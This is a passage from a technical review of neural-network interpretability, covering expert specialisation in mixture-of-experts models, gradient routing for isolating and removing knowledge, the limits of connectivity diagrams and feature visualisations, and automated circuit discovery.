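Researchers disagree about what the experts in MoE models specialise in. The OLMoE and DeepSeek teams describe experts that specialise in broad subjects such as biology or programming. The Mixtral team was surprised to find no obvious link between a text's topic and the experts that processed it. Both the Mixtral and OpenMoE teams found that routing depended more on syntax or on the tokens themselves.

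Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that both accounts are incomplete and that experts perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. They first trained probes in 12 models to detect 58 concepts, including parts of speech and features of code, from the activations of k neurons, with k between 1 and 64. If a probe works well with k = 1, a single neuron tracks the concept. Single-neuron probes did much better in MoE models than in dense ones, and best in models that use a small share of their experts for each token. Probes on OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, did better than probes on a related dense model that uses 7 billion.

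Part of this advantage may come from how Herbst and colleagues chose the neurons. For each concept, they kept the best result from any layer of a dense model, but from any expert in any layer of an MoE model. OLMoE has 16 layers of 64 experts, so it had 1,024 chances to produce a good neuron, while a dense model had one per layer. Each expert's probes also used only tokens that the router had sent to that expert, which may have made some concepts easier to pick out.

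Herbst and colleagues then labelled whole experts in three models. For each expert, they ranked passages by the size of its largest contribution to the residual stream, pᵢ‖Eᵢ(x)‖, and gave the top 20 to a language model, which wrote a one-sentence description of the expert. A second language model used the description to predict whether the expert was active in each of 20 other passages, half of which had activated it. F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were above 0.8 for most descriptions.

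Some labels are very specific. One OLMoE expert promotes the closing brackets of LaTeX commands, another completes chemical names ending in "-amine" or "-ase", and a third supplies abbreviations used in role-playing games. An expert in Qwen3 responds to the administrative geography of Iran.

To check the labels, Herbst and colleagues wrote new sentences for 30 OLMoE experts. Each sentence had a word that should activate the expert and a word the expert should then promote. In most cases the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the promoted word. But OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer for each token, so any expert that the router chose and that contributed positively to the word would be in the top eight. The test therefore confirms that the labels predict routing, but is weaker evidence of how much each expert matters. Removing the expert and seeing whether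 the prediction fails would test that more directly.

Their statistical argument that experts specialise in narrow tasks also needs care. They sorted the model's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 groups of related tokens and measured how far the tokens each expert promotes differ from its layer's average. In late layers, experts looked much more specialised with 5,000 groups than with 10. But merging groups can only hide differences, so almost any expert that prefers some tokens would score higher with finer groups. The steep rise in scores in late layers is better evidence, because every layer is scored with the same groups.

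### Unrelated jobs in one expert

A layer typically has between 8 and 128 experts, far fewer than the number of distinct subjects and constructions in ordinary text, so each expert has to handle many of them. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) asked whether the subjects and constructions that share an expert are related. They use the term "superposed specialisation" for the case where they are unrelated, by analogy with the neurons that represent both cars and dogs.

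They give two reasons to expect it. Features that rarely occur together interfere less when they share an expert, so combining unrelated features can help. Load balancing may also lead experts to combine unrelated features. If the model balances its experts over a small batch of text that is mostly about cooking, the router has to spread the cooking tokens over all the experts, even though a cooking specialist would handle them better.

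To test this, Lasy and colleagues used features that sparse autoencoders had found in the activations. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted whether the router would choose it, had a language model describe each one, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert devoted to one subject should have all 20 features in a single cluster. On average, an expert's features were spread over 10.8 clusters in OLMoE and 11.3 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, compared with about 16.6 if the features were assigned at random.

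Experts are therefore more coherent than chance, but much less coherent than they would be if each handled a single subject. However, expecting each expert to match exactly one cluster is rather strict. Anatomy, diseases and medical procedures could easily fall into three of the 50 clusters, and most people would still call an expert on all three a medical expert. Some of the descriptions are better evidence than the average that one expert can handle unrelated subjects. One expert responds to both C preprocessor directives and spices and herbs, and another to both medical conditions and electronic components.

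RouterInterp, a method for describing experts, shows a language model examples for 45 features, including cases where a feature is active but the router chose other experts. The language model then writes a description of the expert, which can list several unrelated triggers. A second model tests the description on 100 new passages, 15 of which activate the expert.

| Method | F1 on gpt-oss-20b | F1 on OLMoE |
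|---|---|---|
| List of the expert's most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The method of Herbst and colleagues does far worse here than in their own test, partly because this test is harder. Answering "active" every time scores 0.67 in their test, where half the passages are positive, but only 0.26 in this one, where 15% are. Their test also took its positive passages from those where the expert contributes most. Both results may be right, because an expert could make its largest contributions when closing LaTeX brackets and still process tokens for dozens of other reasons. A label based on its largest contributions would then describe those cases accurately but the rest poorly.

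Even RouterInterp's descriptions leave a lot unexplained. On gpt-oss-20b, one version had an average precision of 0.47 and recall of 0.64. If 15 of 100 passages are positive, that means finding about 10 of them and wrongly picking about 11 others. The descriptions cover only when the router chooses an expert, not what the expert then computes.

Other studies have found experts that are important for a particular language, for writing code or for refusing unsafe requests. Lasy and colleagues accept these findings but point out that an expert can be important for Spanish even if Spanish is a small part of what it processes.

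### Specialised neurons in mixed experts

If an expert does several jobs, its neurons might divide them up. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, measured how much each neuron contributes to a subject:

I = √(Σ (p·a)²) × ‖w‖

For each token, p is the routing weight of the neuron's expert and a is the neuron's activation. The sum runs over all tokens in texts on the subject, and ‖w‖ is the size of the neuron's outgoing weights. Zhou and colleagues scored the neurons of six models on chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code, and selected the top 6.25% in each layer.

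The neurons selected for two separate samples of text on the same subject overlapped by 58–74%, depending on the model. For samples on different subjects, the overlap was 15–24%, and random selection would give about 6%. The router sending similar texts to the same experts does not fully explain the overlap within a subject. Zhou and colleagues calculated the overlap expected if each expert supplied the same number of neurons but chosen at random. The real overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points higher, so the specialisation also exists inside experts.

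This helps explain why the two camps found different things. For each subject, 13% to 23% of experts held a disproportionate share of the neurons selected for that subject alone, and the router tended to use these experts more often when processing that subject. Researchers who look for experts associated with a subject will therefore find some. But these experts also contain neurons for other subjects, so the boundaries between experts don't match those between subjects.

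Which neurons are selected also depends on the format of the text. The sets found with multiple-choice questions and with free-form text about the same subject overlapped by only 35% on average, about half the overlap between two samples in the same format. Some of the "medical" neurons found with exam questions may therefore be related to the exam format rather than to medicine.

People who watch only the router can also miss changes during training. Zhou and colleagues compared training checkpoints of OLMoE and found that the correlation between neurons' importance rankings had fallen to 0.34 between the first and last checkpoints they compared. Neurons kept changing rank within experts even when routing hardly changed.

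### Smaller experts

One response to mixed experts is to use many more, smaller ones. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) found that in image classifiers, some experts in layers with 32 experts handled unrelated classes, such as alligators and limousines. As the number of experts rose to 1,024, more of them handled a single class. Park, Ahn and colleagues apply the same idea to language models in Monet, short for "mixture of monosemantic experts", meaning experts with one meaning each. According to Lasy and colleagues, Monet shows that routing becomes easier to interpret with many more experts.

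*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) uses rank-one experts, which are almost as small as possible and can each write in only one direction. It describes these experts as having a single meaning by construction, yet it counts only 15% of them as specialists in a recognisable category such as time, geography or finance. An expert that is too small to do more than one thing can still do something people have no name for. Very small experts also bring back the problem of module size. Even in OLMoE, the router can choose 8 of 64 experts in about 4.4 billion ways.

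### One pool of experts per document

In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) took the opposite approach and trained groups of experts to work together. They reasoned that the tokens of a document usually belong to one subject, so they routed each token to experts from a pool shared by the whole document. The only extra information this requires is where each document begins and ends, so nobody has to label the subjects.

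The router first computes its usual probabilities for every token. EMO averages them over the document and puts the d experts with the highest averages in the pool. It then sets the probabilities of all other experts to zero and rescales the rest:

p̂ᵢ = pᵢ ÷ (sum of p over the pool), for experts in the pool

Suppose a token has probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 for four experts, and its document's pool contains the first, third and fourth. An ordinary router with k = 2 would choose the first two experts. EMO excludes the second, rescales the remaining probabilities to 0.71, 0.21 and 0.07, and chooses the first and third. If the pool size d equals k, every token in the document uses the same experts. If the pool contains every expert, the model is an ordinary MoE. Wang and colleagues chose d at random for each document, because a model trained with a fixed pool size worked poorly with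 groups of any other size.

Load balancing was the main difficulty. Developers often calculate the balancing loss over a few documents at a time, which rewards spreading each document over many experts, the opposite of what a shared pool requires. Wang and colleagues calculated it over documents from many processors at once, so mathematical texts could use some experts and recipes others, as long as the total load was even. Lasy and colleagues suggest that the pressure to spread each document over many experts is a cause of superposed specialisation. It can't be the only cause, because the standard model that Wang and colleagues trained for comparison apparently also balanced its load across many documents, and its routing still followed surface patterns.

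Both models had 14 billion parameters, of which about 1 billion were active for each token. Each layer had 128 experts, one of them shared, and each token used eight experts. After training on a trillion tokens, the complete models had these scores.

| Benchmark | Standard MoE | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Average of nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Average of five tests with free-form answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
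| MMLU (academic and professional subjects) | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.9 | 12.0 |

EMO is slightly worse than the standard model on four of the five rows and solves about 14% fewer of the mathematics problems, although Wang and colleagues say the two match. The pool restriction seems to hurt performance slightly.

The benefit appears when most of the experts are removed. For each subject in MMLU and MMLU-Pro, Wang and colleagues ranked the experts by their average routing probability on a few examples, kept the highest-ranked ones and deleted the rest. EMO's accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point with 25% of the experts left and by about 3 with 12.5% left. The standard model lost about 10 and 15 points, respectively. Guessing on MMLU's four-option questions gives 25%, so a loss of 15 points would leave the standard model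 barely better than guessing. EMO's 3-point loss is still about a sixth of its margin over guessing.

The groups also correspond to subjects that people recognise. Wang and colleagues took the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 documents and sorted them into 32 clusters by the experts they used. In the standard model, the clusters were categories such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. In EMO, they included health, news reporting, US politics, and film and book reviews. Tokens from one document mostly fell into the same cluster, as expected, because the training rule makes them share experts. Different documents on related subjects also came to use similar experts, which is more informative. Wang and colleagues confirmed this pattern on 20 million documents with human-assigned subjects and found it clearest in the later layers.

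### Usable is not the same as understood

EMO's results are strong evidence that a group of experts is sufficient for most of a subject's work, but they don't establish that the group is necessary. Wang and colleagues suggest switching groups off as a future application, for example disabling the experts for gambling or adult content in a children's product.

The groups can't be fully separate from each other either. If each of 16 MMLU subjects keeps 32 of the 128 experts in a layer, each expert belongs to four groups on average. Deleting all the experts for physics would probably also make the model worse at mathematics.

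A group's label also doesn't explain what happens inside it. A quarter of the experts in a model with 14 billion parameters still contain several billion weights, and knowing that they serve mathematics doesn't help a person predict which problems the model will get wrong. Claude Code, an AI coding tool, wrote the labels, which summarise the text in each cluster. They are useful for deciding where to look, and Wang and colleagues propose using them to monitor models, for example by investigating a mathematics answer that relies heavily on experts for creative writing.

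### Deciding where a network learns

With EMO, developers learn only after training which subjects the groups serve, whereas gradient routing lets them choose a part's subject beforehand. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) use labels on the training data to decide which parameters each example is allowed to update, though the whole network still processes every input.

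Training works out how to change each weight by passing gradients backwards through the network. A gradient measures how much the loss would change if a given value changed. Gradient routing multiplies the gradient on each connection by a number α that depends on the example:

gradient at v = Σ α(v,u) × (gradient at u) × ∂u/∂v

The sum runs over every unit u that receives input from v. If every α is 1, training proceeds as usual. If an α is 0, nothing learned from that example can pass back along that connection. In code, the rule takes one line:

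```
x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()
```

The two terms always add up to the original activation, so the output doesn't change. The `detach` function blocks the gradient, so learning happens only where the mask is 1.

In a small demonstration, Cloud and colleagues trained an autoencoder to compress pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstruct them. They masked the gradients so that the digits 0 to 4 updated only the first 16 numbers and the digits 5 to 9 only the other 16. If a picture of a 3 produced gradients of 0.4 on a number in the first half and −0.2 on one in the second, the mask would keep the 0.4 and change the −0.2 to 0. An L1 penalty on the 32 numbers discouraged each half from carrying unnecessary information. The penalty mattered because an autoencoder trained on only five of the digits can reconstruct the other five quite well, so masking the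 gradients alone might not have kept the two groups of digits in separate halves.

To test the split, the researchers trained a new decoder to reconstruct every digit from the second half alone. It could draw 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced nearly the same blur each time. This is stronger evidence for the split than good reconstructions of 5 to 9 alone, because it shows that the second half lacks most of the information about 0 to 4.

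The method also works when only some of the relevant data has labels. In a language model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues confined what the model learned from predicting the word "California" to one dimension of the residual stream in the middle layers. That dimension also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which had no labels. They call this absorption. Once a reserved part has learned something useful, it also reduces the error on related unlabeled examples, so training pushes the rest of the network less strongly to learn the same thing.

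The separation was less complete in a larger experiment. Cloud and colleagues took a model with 700 million parameters and reserved 80 MLP neurons in each of eight layers for 20 words related to virology. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on texts about dangerous biology but by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the model was clearly using them for ordinary text too. Brief training on ordinary text repaired most of that damage. After some retraining on two of the biology texts, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology and only 0.03 above it on ordinary text.

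### A later version of gradient routing

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces selective gradient masking, which changes the rule so that the rest of the model learns to work without the reserved part. The method treats three kinds of training data differently.

| Training data | Parameters used | Parameters updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the chosen subject | All | Reserved part only |
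| Labelled as something else | All but the reserved part | All but the reserved part |
| No label | All | All |

They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. After training, they set the reserved part to zero. At any given level of performance on other subjects, this removed more knowledge of biology than leaving the biology articles out of the training data. Articles on medicine or chemistry also contain some biology, and absorption seems to have drawn part of it into the reserved neurons. Using the method was equivalent to losing 5–6% of the computing power used for training.

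The knowledge was also hard to restore. With further training on biology, the model needed 350 steps to get back to the level of an ordinary model. A model treated with a standard unlearning method, which edits a model after training, needed only 50. So the knowledge of biology had largely been removed, rather than just made harder to reach.

Shilov and colleagues trained models on English and Spanish stories and measured how much Spanish the network learned outside the part reserved for it. When a fifth of the Spanish text had no label, the rest of the network learned as much from those 144 million tokens as an ordinary model would from about 1 million. This leakage shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but these are all tiny models, and the researchers present their results as a proof of concept. Other groups have adapted the idea to isolate memorised examples,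 or to move unwanted knowledge into new neurons after training.

### Knowing the subject but not the mechanism

A developer who uses gradient routing knows a module's subject before training begins, whereas a researcher who finds a module by clustering still has to work out what it does. Knowing the subject may be enough for removing dangerous knowledge. Cloud and colleagues argue that controlling a few important mechanisms could make a full understanding of the network unnecessary.

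A module's label describes the data that shaped it, but the module may do other things too. In the Wikipedia experiment, 90% of the articles outside biology had no label, so they could also update the reserved neurons. Studying 64 neurons per layer is far easier than studying 4,096, but the masking rule doesn't make any individual neuron easier to interpret. Nobody can tell from the label whether the neurons store separate facts about species or a general rule for recognising Latin names.

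The developer must also choose the subject in advance. A model trained to keep biology in one place has no place reserved for deception or any other behaviour that nobody labelled. Expert groups like EMO's can form around subjects that nobody listed, but someone then has to discover which subject each group covers.

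## What a drawing of a network can and cannot show

A network with few connections, most of them short, is simple enough to draw, so people can look for its modules by eye. Liu and colleagues propose this as a complement to probes and interventions. Their drawings reveal a lot, but readers need to know what the lines leave out, and a shape that looks modular can mislead them about how the network works.

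### How to read a connectivity diagram

A connectivity diagram has a point for every neuron, in the position it had during training, and a line for every weight, however small. Liu and colleagues divide each weight by the largest absolute weight in its layer and make the line's thickness proportional to the result. Positive weights are blue and negative ones are red. The diagrams look sparse because readers can't see the thinnest lines.

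The positions mean something only because training penalised long connections. In a drawing of an ordinary network, two neighbours may have nothing in common.

Each layer has its own scale, so line thickness can't be compared between layers. Suppose the largest weight is 10 in one layer and 0.1 in the next. A weight of 1 in the first layer is drawn at a tenth of the full thickness, while a weight of 0.1 in the second is drawn at full thickness, although it is ten times smaller. In a simple ReLU network this may be harmless, because the next layer can make up for a change of scale. But the formula networks use SiLU, which behaves differently for large and small inputs. The table shows the output of a SiLU neuron with one incoming weight and no bias.

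| Incoming weight | Output when the input is 1 | Output when the input is −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.00 | −0.0005 |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | −0.048 |

The first neuron blocks negative inputs almost completely, and the second lets both signs through almost equally. If each weight is the largest in its layer, the lines that represent the two weights look the same in the drawing.

Weights drawn as faint lines can also have a large combined effect. Suppose a neuron has one incoming weight of 1 and a hundred of 0.02. If the line for the largest weight is three pixels wide, each of the others should be 0.06 pixels wide, which is too thin to see. When all the inputs equal 1, the invisible weights contribute 2 in total, twice as much as the visible one. When the inputs vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the small contributions mostly cancel, and their typical total is 0.02 ×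 √100 = 0.2. The diagram doesn't show which case applies. The simplest check is to set every weight that is too thin to see to zero and measure the loss again.

Biases have no lines at all. In the network for independent functions, the module that computes sin(πx) works out as

−2.27x + 1.72σ(−0.91σ(−3.24x + 1.54) + 2.63) − 2.10

At x = 0.5 the right answer is 1, and this formula gives 1.05. A reader who took the weights from a drawing and assumed the biases were zero would get −0.90.

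### Three branches that are not three voters

One of the most modular-looking diagrams comes from a network that adds two numbers modulo 59, as on a clock with 59 hours. The network represents each number as an embedding of 32 trainable values, and it has two hidden layers and 59 outputs, one for each possible answer. After brain-inspired modular training, the diagram looks like a tree with three roots, which Liu and colleagues call A, B and C.

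When the embedding values that belong to each root are plotted for all 59 numbers, those for A and B each form a circle in two dimensions, and those for C form a bow tie in three. Circles make sense for numbers that wrap around. Earlier researchers had found them in similar networks, but only after applying a method such as principal component analysis, which finds the directions with the most variation. Here the circles line up with individual neurons, which makes them easier to find by looking. They probably line up this way because the L1 penalty also applied to the embeddings.

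Liu and colleagues then removed the branches one at a time. Accuracy fell from 100% to 15.25% without A, 29.33% without B and 33.67% without C. They conclude that the branches cooperate, "similar to majority voting for error correction".

The branches do seem to cooperate, but these numbers don't fit majority voting. If three branches vote and the network is always right, at least two of them must be right about every sum. Removing one branch therefore leaves at least one that is right. If the remaining two agree, their answer is correct, and if they disagree, picking one at random gives the correct answer half the time. Accuracy would then fall to about 50% at worst, and would stay at 100% if each branch could do the whole task alone. All three measured values are far below 50%.

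More likely, each branch supplies evidence that the others lack. Nanda and colleagues found that an ordinary network does modular addition with trigonometric identities, and something similar would explain the drop. Suppose a branch gives each candidate answer a score of

cos(360° × fd/59)

where d is how far the candidate is from the right answer and f is the number of times the branch's circle winds round as the numbers run from 0 to 58. With f = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.994. A small error somewhere in the network could reverse that order. If a second branch has f = 8 and the network adds the two scores, the right answer gets 2 and the best wrong answer, seven steps away, gets 1.68. The gap is now more than 50 times as large. Losing either branch would leave the network vulnerable to small errors, although neither branch contains a copy of the other.

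This is only a possible mechanism, and it's not obvious how the bow tie would fit in. Recording the scores each branch gives to all 59 answers would test the mechanism. Each remaining pair of branches still does far better than guessing, which would be right 1.7% of the time, so the pairs hold part of the information.

Liu and colleagues also trained the network from other starting points. The number of modules was usually odd, which they take as evidence that the modules vote on the answer. But an odd number of voters rules out ties only when there are two options. This network has 59 possible answers, so three voters can each choose a different one.

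The other diagrams show how much a single picture depends on chance. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of one millionth to the starting weights noticeably changed the connections near the output, though the modules stayed in mostly the same places. The diagrams repeatedly show a group of three neurons in one layer connecting to a single neuron in the next.

The branches are separate before the output, where hardly any visible lines connect them. But the network adds up their results at the output, and removing any branch ruins most of the answers. A reader who saw only the tree could easily have guessed that a branch could be removed without doing so much damage.

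### Pictures of what a unit responds to

A connectivity diagram shows which neurons are linked, but not what they respond to. In image classifiers, researchers usually find that out by collecting the photographs that activate a unit most strongly, or by making a synthetic image called a feature visualisation. To make one, they start from random noise and change the pixels step by step to raise the unit's activation. The resulting image can activate the unit without resembling anything natural, so researchers add constraints by hand. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that these constraints may introduce biases.

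Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose feature visualisations have nothing to do with how they process photographs. In one, a unit A responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a doughnut. The trick needs an existing feather unit F, an existing doughnut unit D, and a small classifier E that outputs 1 for natural photographs and 0 for synthetic images. Two further units combine them, with k a large constant:

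B = ReLU(D − kE), C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E)), A = B + C

With k = 100, a photograph of a feather that gives F = 8 and D = 1 makes B zero and C 8, so A is 8. While someone is generating a visualisation, the classifier E outputs 0, so C is zero and A equals D. Raising A's activation then produces a picture of a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues used the same method to shuffle the visualisations of every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. An auditor who relied on the pictures alone would be fooled, but would find the classifier by tracing the connections into A.

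A second experiment matters more, because most developers have no reason to sabotage their own networks. Geirhos and colleagues took an unmodified InceptionV1 and made visualisations of its output units, each of which stands for a known class. If a visualisation for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the activity it produced resembled that for cat photographs about as little as the activity for photographs of unrelated classes did, and the similarity rose only in the last third. The experiment covers one visualisation method and one network, but much of the early work on circuits relied on both.

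A feature visualisation approximates the input that activates a unit most, which shows little about how the unit responds to other inputs. For example, a unit that responds to all dogs and a unit that responds only to beagles could both have a maximum activation of 1 for the same picture of a beagle and a minimum of 0 for a blank wall. No one could tell from those two images whether the unit responds to poodles. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, knowing these extremes can't guarantee a correct prediction even of whether a new input's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. This is a worst-case result, so people might still predict well in practice.

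### Whether people can predict a unit's behaviour

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed participants reference images for a unit in InceptionV1 and asked them to pick which of two new photographs excited it strongly. Participants were right 82% of the time when the reference images were feature visualisations and 92% when they were ordinary photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. Without reference images, accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Experts did no better than lay people.

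Photographs might still mislead people about what excites a unit, because dogs' eyes nearly always appear together with dogs' faces. Synthetic images are supposed to isolate the part that matters. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this by showing participants two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and asking which copy excited the unit more. Participants were right 60% of the time with no reference images and 66% to 68% of the time with them, and synthetic images had no clear advantage over natural ones.

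Both experiments used photographs that excite a unit very strongly. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine image models. With photographs as references, people could tell the images in the whole collection that most excited a unit from those that least excited it about 80% of the time. The researchers then made the task slightly harder for two models by taking the strong image from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs and fell nearly to chance with synthetic images. Some units that were easy in the first task became hard in the second, so a good score on extreme images is weak evidence about a unit's ordinary behaviour. Models with more parameters or more training data were no easier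 to interpret.

More recent work finds the same weakness in other kinds of explanation. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) reports that the most interpretable sparse autoencoder features are predictable at all activation strengths, while predictions for the others become much less accurate as activations weaken.

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested written descriptions of neurons over the full range of inputs. Paid raters marked which pictures fitted the descriptions of 200 randomly chosen neurons in two image models. Across five methods of writing descriptions, the average correlation between whether a picture fitted the description and how strongly it activated the neuron ranged from 0.12 to 0.19. Even a correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation in a neuron's activation.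 The best method was the only one designed to describe all of a neuron's activations rather than mainly the strongest.

The raters were wrong about 13% of the time, which lowers these figures and is a serious problem for rare concepts. If 100 out of 10,000 pictures contain a lizard, raters with this error rate would correctly mark 87 of them and wrongly mark 1,287 others. Oikarinen and colleagues used a statistical correction and also scored the descriptions with an image model instead of people. The best method then reached 0.24 for one network and 0.30 for the other, so rater error only partly explains the low scores.

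Naming a feature is also easier than predicting how it will respond. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, showed 16 people the images that most strongly activated two features of an image model. Most participants correctly named the features "branches" and "water". But when they predicted how strongly each feature would respond to other images, their predictions correlated with the real activations at only 0.51 and 0.63 on average. A language model given captions of the images did better, at 0.66 and 0.88. Two features can't show how well people would predict in general, but few features are easier to name than these.

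Better-looking pictures don't necessarily solve this problem. In a study with 58 participants, *VITAL* (2025) found that its feature visualisations were easier to understand than those of earlier methods. In the three main tasks, participants judged how well an image matched a word, judged how well it matched reference photographs, and described it in a few words. These tasks test whether people recognise what a picture shows, which is easier than predicting when the unit will be active.

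### Attractive cases and disagreement

The most positive recent result comes from *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), in which five medical experts read descriptions of neurons in a medical search system and judged whether each neuron would be active on a given passage. Their averaged judgements were right for 27 of 30 passages. But the researchers drew the 30 neurons from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, and half of the passages activated the neuron being judged. The result shows that experts can use good descriptions, but not how many neurons have one.

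*Sparse Transformer* (2026) deals with selection better by sampling neurons at random. Its researchers inspected 20 neurons from a sparse language model and found a recognisable concept for each, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story. For another random sample of 100, a language model wrote descriptions from the examples that activated each neuron most strongly, then used them to sort new text with 87% accuracy, compared with about 61% for a dense model of similar ability. Strong activations were overrepresented among the active examples in this test, so the descriptions may be less accurate for weak ones.

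Selection doesn't always make a large difference. Borowski and colleagues compared random units with ones that earlier researchers had picked as especially interpretable, and people predicted the responses of the picked units only slightly better. Selection is probably a greater risk with connectivity diagrams, because anyone who trains a network from many starting points can publish only the tidiest diagram. Liu and colleagues reduced this risk by printing diagrams from several starting points.

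People also disagree about what they see. Participants in the experiment by Borowski and colleagues differed widely in how interpretable they found the synthetic images. In the study by Chiaburu and colleagues, individual scores for the water feature averaged 0.63, with a standard deviation of 0.31. Automatic scores don't settle such disagreements, because most of the standard measures they compared were only weakly or moderately related to each other.

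All of these experiments concern single units, and no participant had to predict anything from a connectivity diagram. Liu and colleagues judged by eye which of their diagrams were simplest. A basic test would be to give several people the same diagram, ask each to mark the modules, and compare the results.

### How large a drawing can be

A person can follow every line in a drawing with a dozen nodes, such as the string-closing circuit of Gao and colleagues. A drawing of two fully connected layers of 200 neurons each has 40,000 lines. One MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons. Drawn in a row across a screen 3,840 pixels wide, each neuron would get little more than one pixel, and about 2.4 million lines would run into the row from the residual stream.

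The usual solution is to hide most of the lines, but what the drawing shows then depends on the cut-off. With a cut-off at 5% of the largest weight, the hundred weights of 0.02 in the earlier example would disappear. Even for a two-layer transformer, Liu and colleagues drew only the last block and left out its attention to earlier ones.

### From a picture to a test

Drawings are good at showing which parts of a network are unused. In the digit classifier, a reader can see at once that the network doesn't use the edges of the image. The small transformer receives one example of a number x₁ and its multiple wx₁, then a new number x, and has to predict wx. Its residual stream has 32 dimensions, and the diagram shows which of them are still in use. Liu and colleagues plotted the activations of those neurons against w. No single neuron determined w, but two pairs of neurons carried information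 about it in a nonlinear way. Without the diagram, they would have had to check all 496 pairs of dimensions, but they still needed the plots to find out what the neurons represented.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisations to explore a network rather than to confirm claims about it. The same advice applies to connectivity diagrams. The right way to test a claim about a network depends on the claim.

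| What a picture suggests | What to test |
|---|---|
| These neurons do nothing | Delete all of them together and measure the loss |
| These two branches are independent | Change one branch's activations and see whether the other's change, then remove each branch and compare the errors |
| These branches are redundant | Remove one and see whether accuracy stays the same |
| This unit detects dogs | Predict its activation on randomly chosen images, including ones that excite it weakly |

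Writing down the expected result before a test helps, because people can make almost any outcome fit a picture afterwards. Liu and colleagues read a fall in accuracy to 15% as a sign of voting. But someone who expected voting before the test would have predicted a small fall or none.

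## Circuit discovery and probing in modular networks

To explain part of a network's behaviour, researchers usually choose a specific behaviour, locate the parts of the network that carry the relevant information, remove or exchange those parts, propose a mechanism, and then test it on new inputs. If modular training makes networks easier to understand, these steps should take less work or give more reliable answers. Most of the direct evidence on this comes from small image classifiers.

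### From a behaviour to a mechanism

In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien followed these steps to find out how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15". The model continues with a number above 17. They scored the behaviour by subtracting the probability of numbers up to 17 from the probability of larger ones. They also wrote corrupted sentences in which the first year ends in 01, so that almost any ending makes sense.

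Researchers can then use activation patching, in which they run the model on the original sentence but give one component the activation it had on the corrupted one. If the score falls, that component carried information about the 17. The study found early components that respond to the 17 and later ones that make larger numbers more probable.

Researchers still have to choose which behaviour to study after modular training, although a diagram with clear branches may suggest one. Modular training could help more with locating information, because there would be fewer places to look. Patching might also become cleaner, since changing one module would disturb fewer others. If a module contained the whole mechanism, the description could be shorter too. Researchers would still need to check that description, because people can misdescribe separate modules too.

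### Testing one edge at a time

Patching every part by hand takes a long time. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated this step with ACDC, the procedure that Golechha and colleagues later used to measure circuit size. The researcher supplies the behaviour, the corrupted inputs and a graph of the model, whose nodes might be attention heads and MLP layers. ACDC then does the following:

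1. It starts at the output and takes one edge that leads into it.
2. It replaces the signal on that edge with the signal from the corrupted input, and runs the model.
3. It compares the predictions with those of the full model, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. If the divergence rises by less than a threshold τ, the edge stays out. Otherwise ACDC puts it back.
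4. It moves on to the next edge, and then to the next node, until it reaches the input.

On the task with years, ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, all of which researchers had already found by hand.

ACDC tests each edge separately, so fewer edges mean a shorter search. Three layers of eight nodes have 64 + 64 = 128 edges if neighbouring layers are fully connected. Splitting the network into two isolated blocks, each with four nodes per layer, leaves 64 edges. If the behaviour depends on an output in one block, ACDC can ignore the other block and test 32 edges.

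Trained modules rarely reduce the number of tests this much. A penalty like Golechha and colleagues' weakens the links between clusters but seldom removes them, so ACDC still has to test them unless someone deletes them first. In a transformer, the edges between heads and MLP layers run through the residual stream, and dividing the neurons inside an MLP layer doesn't remove any of these edges.

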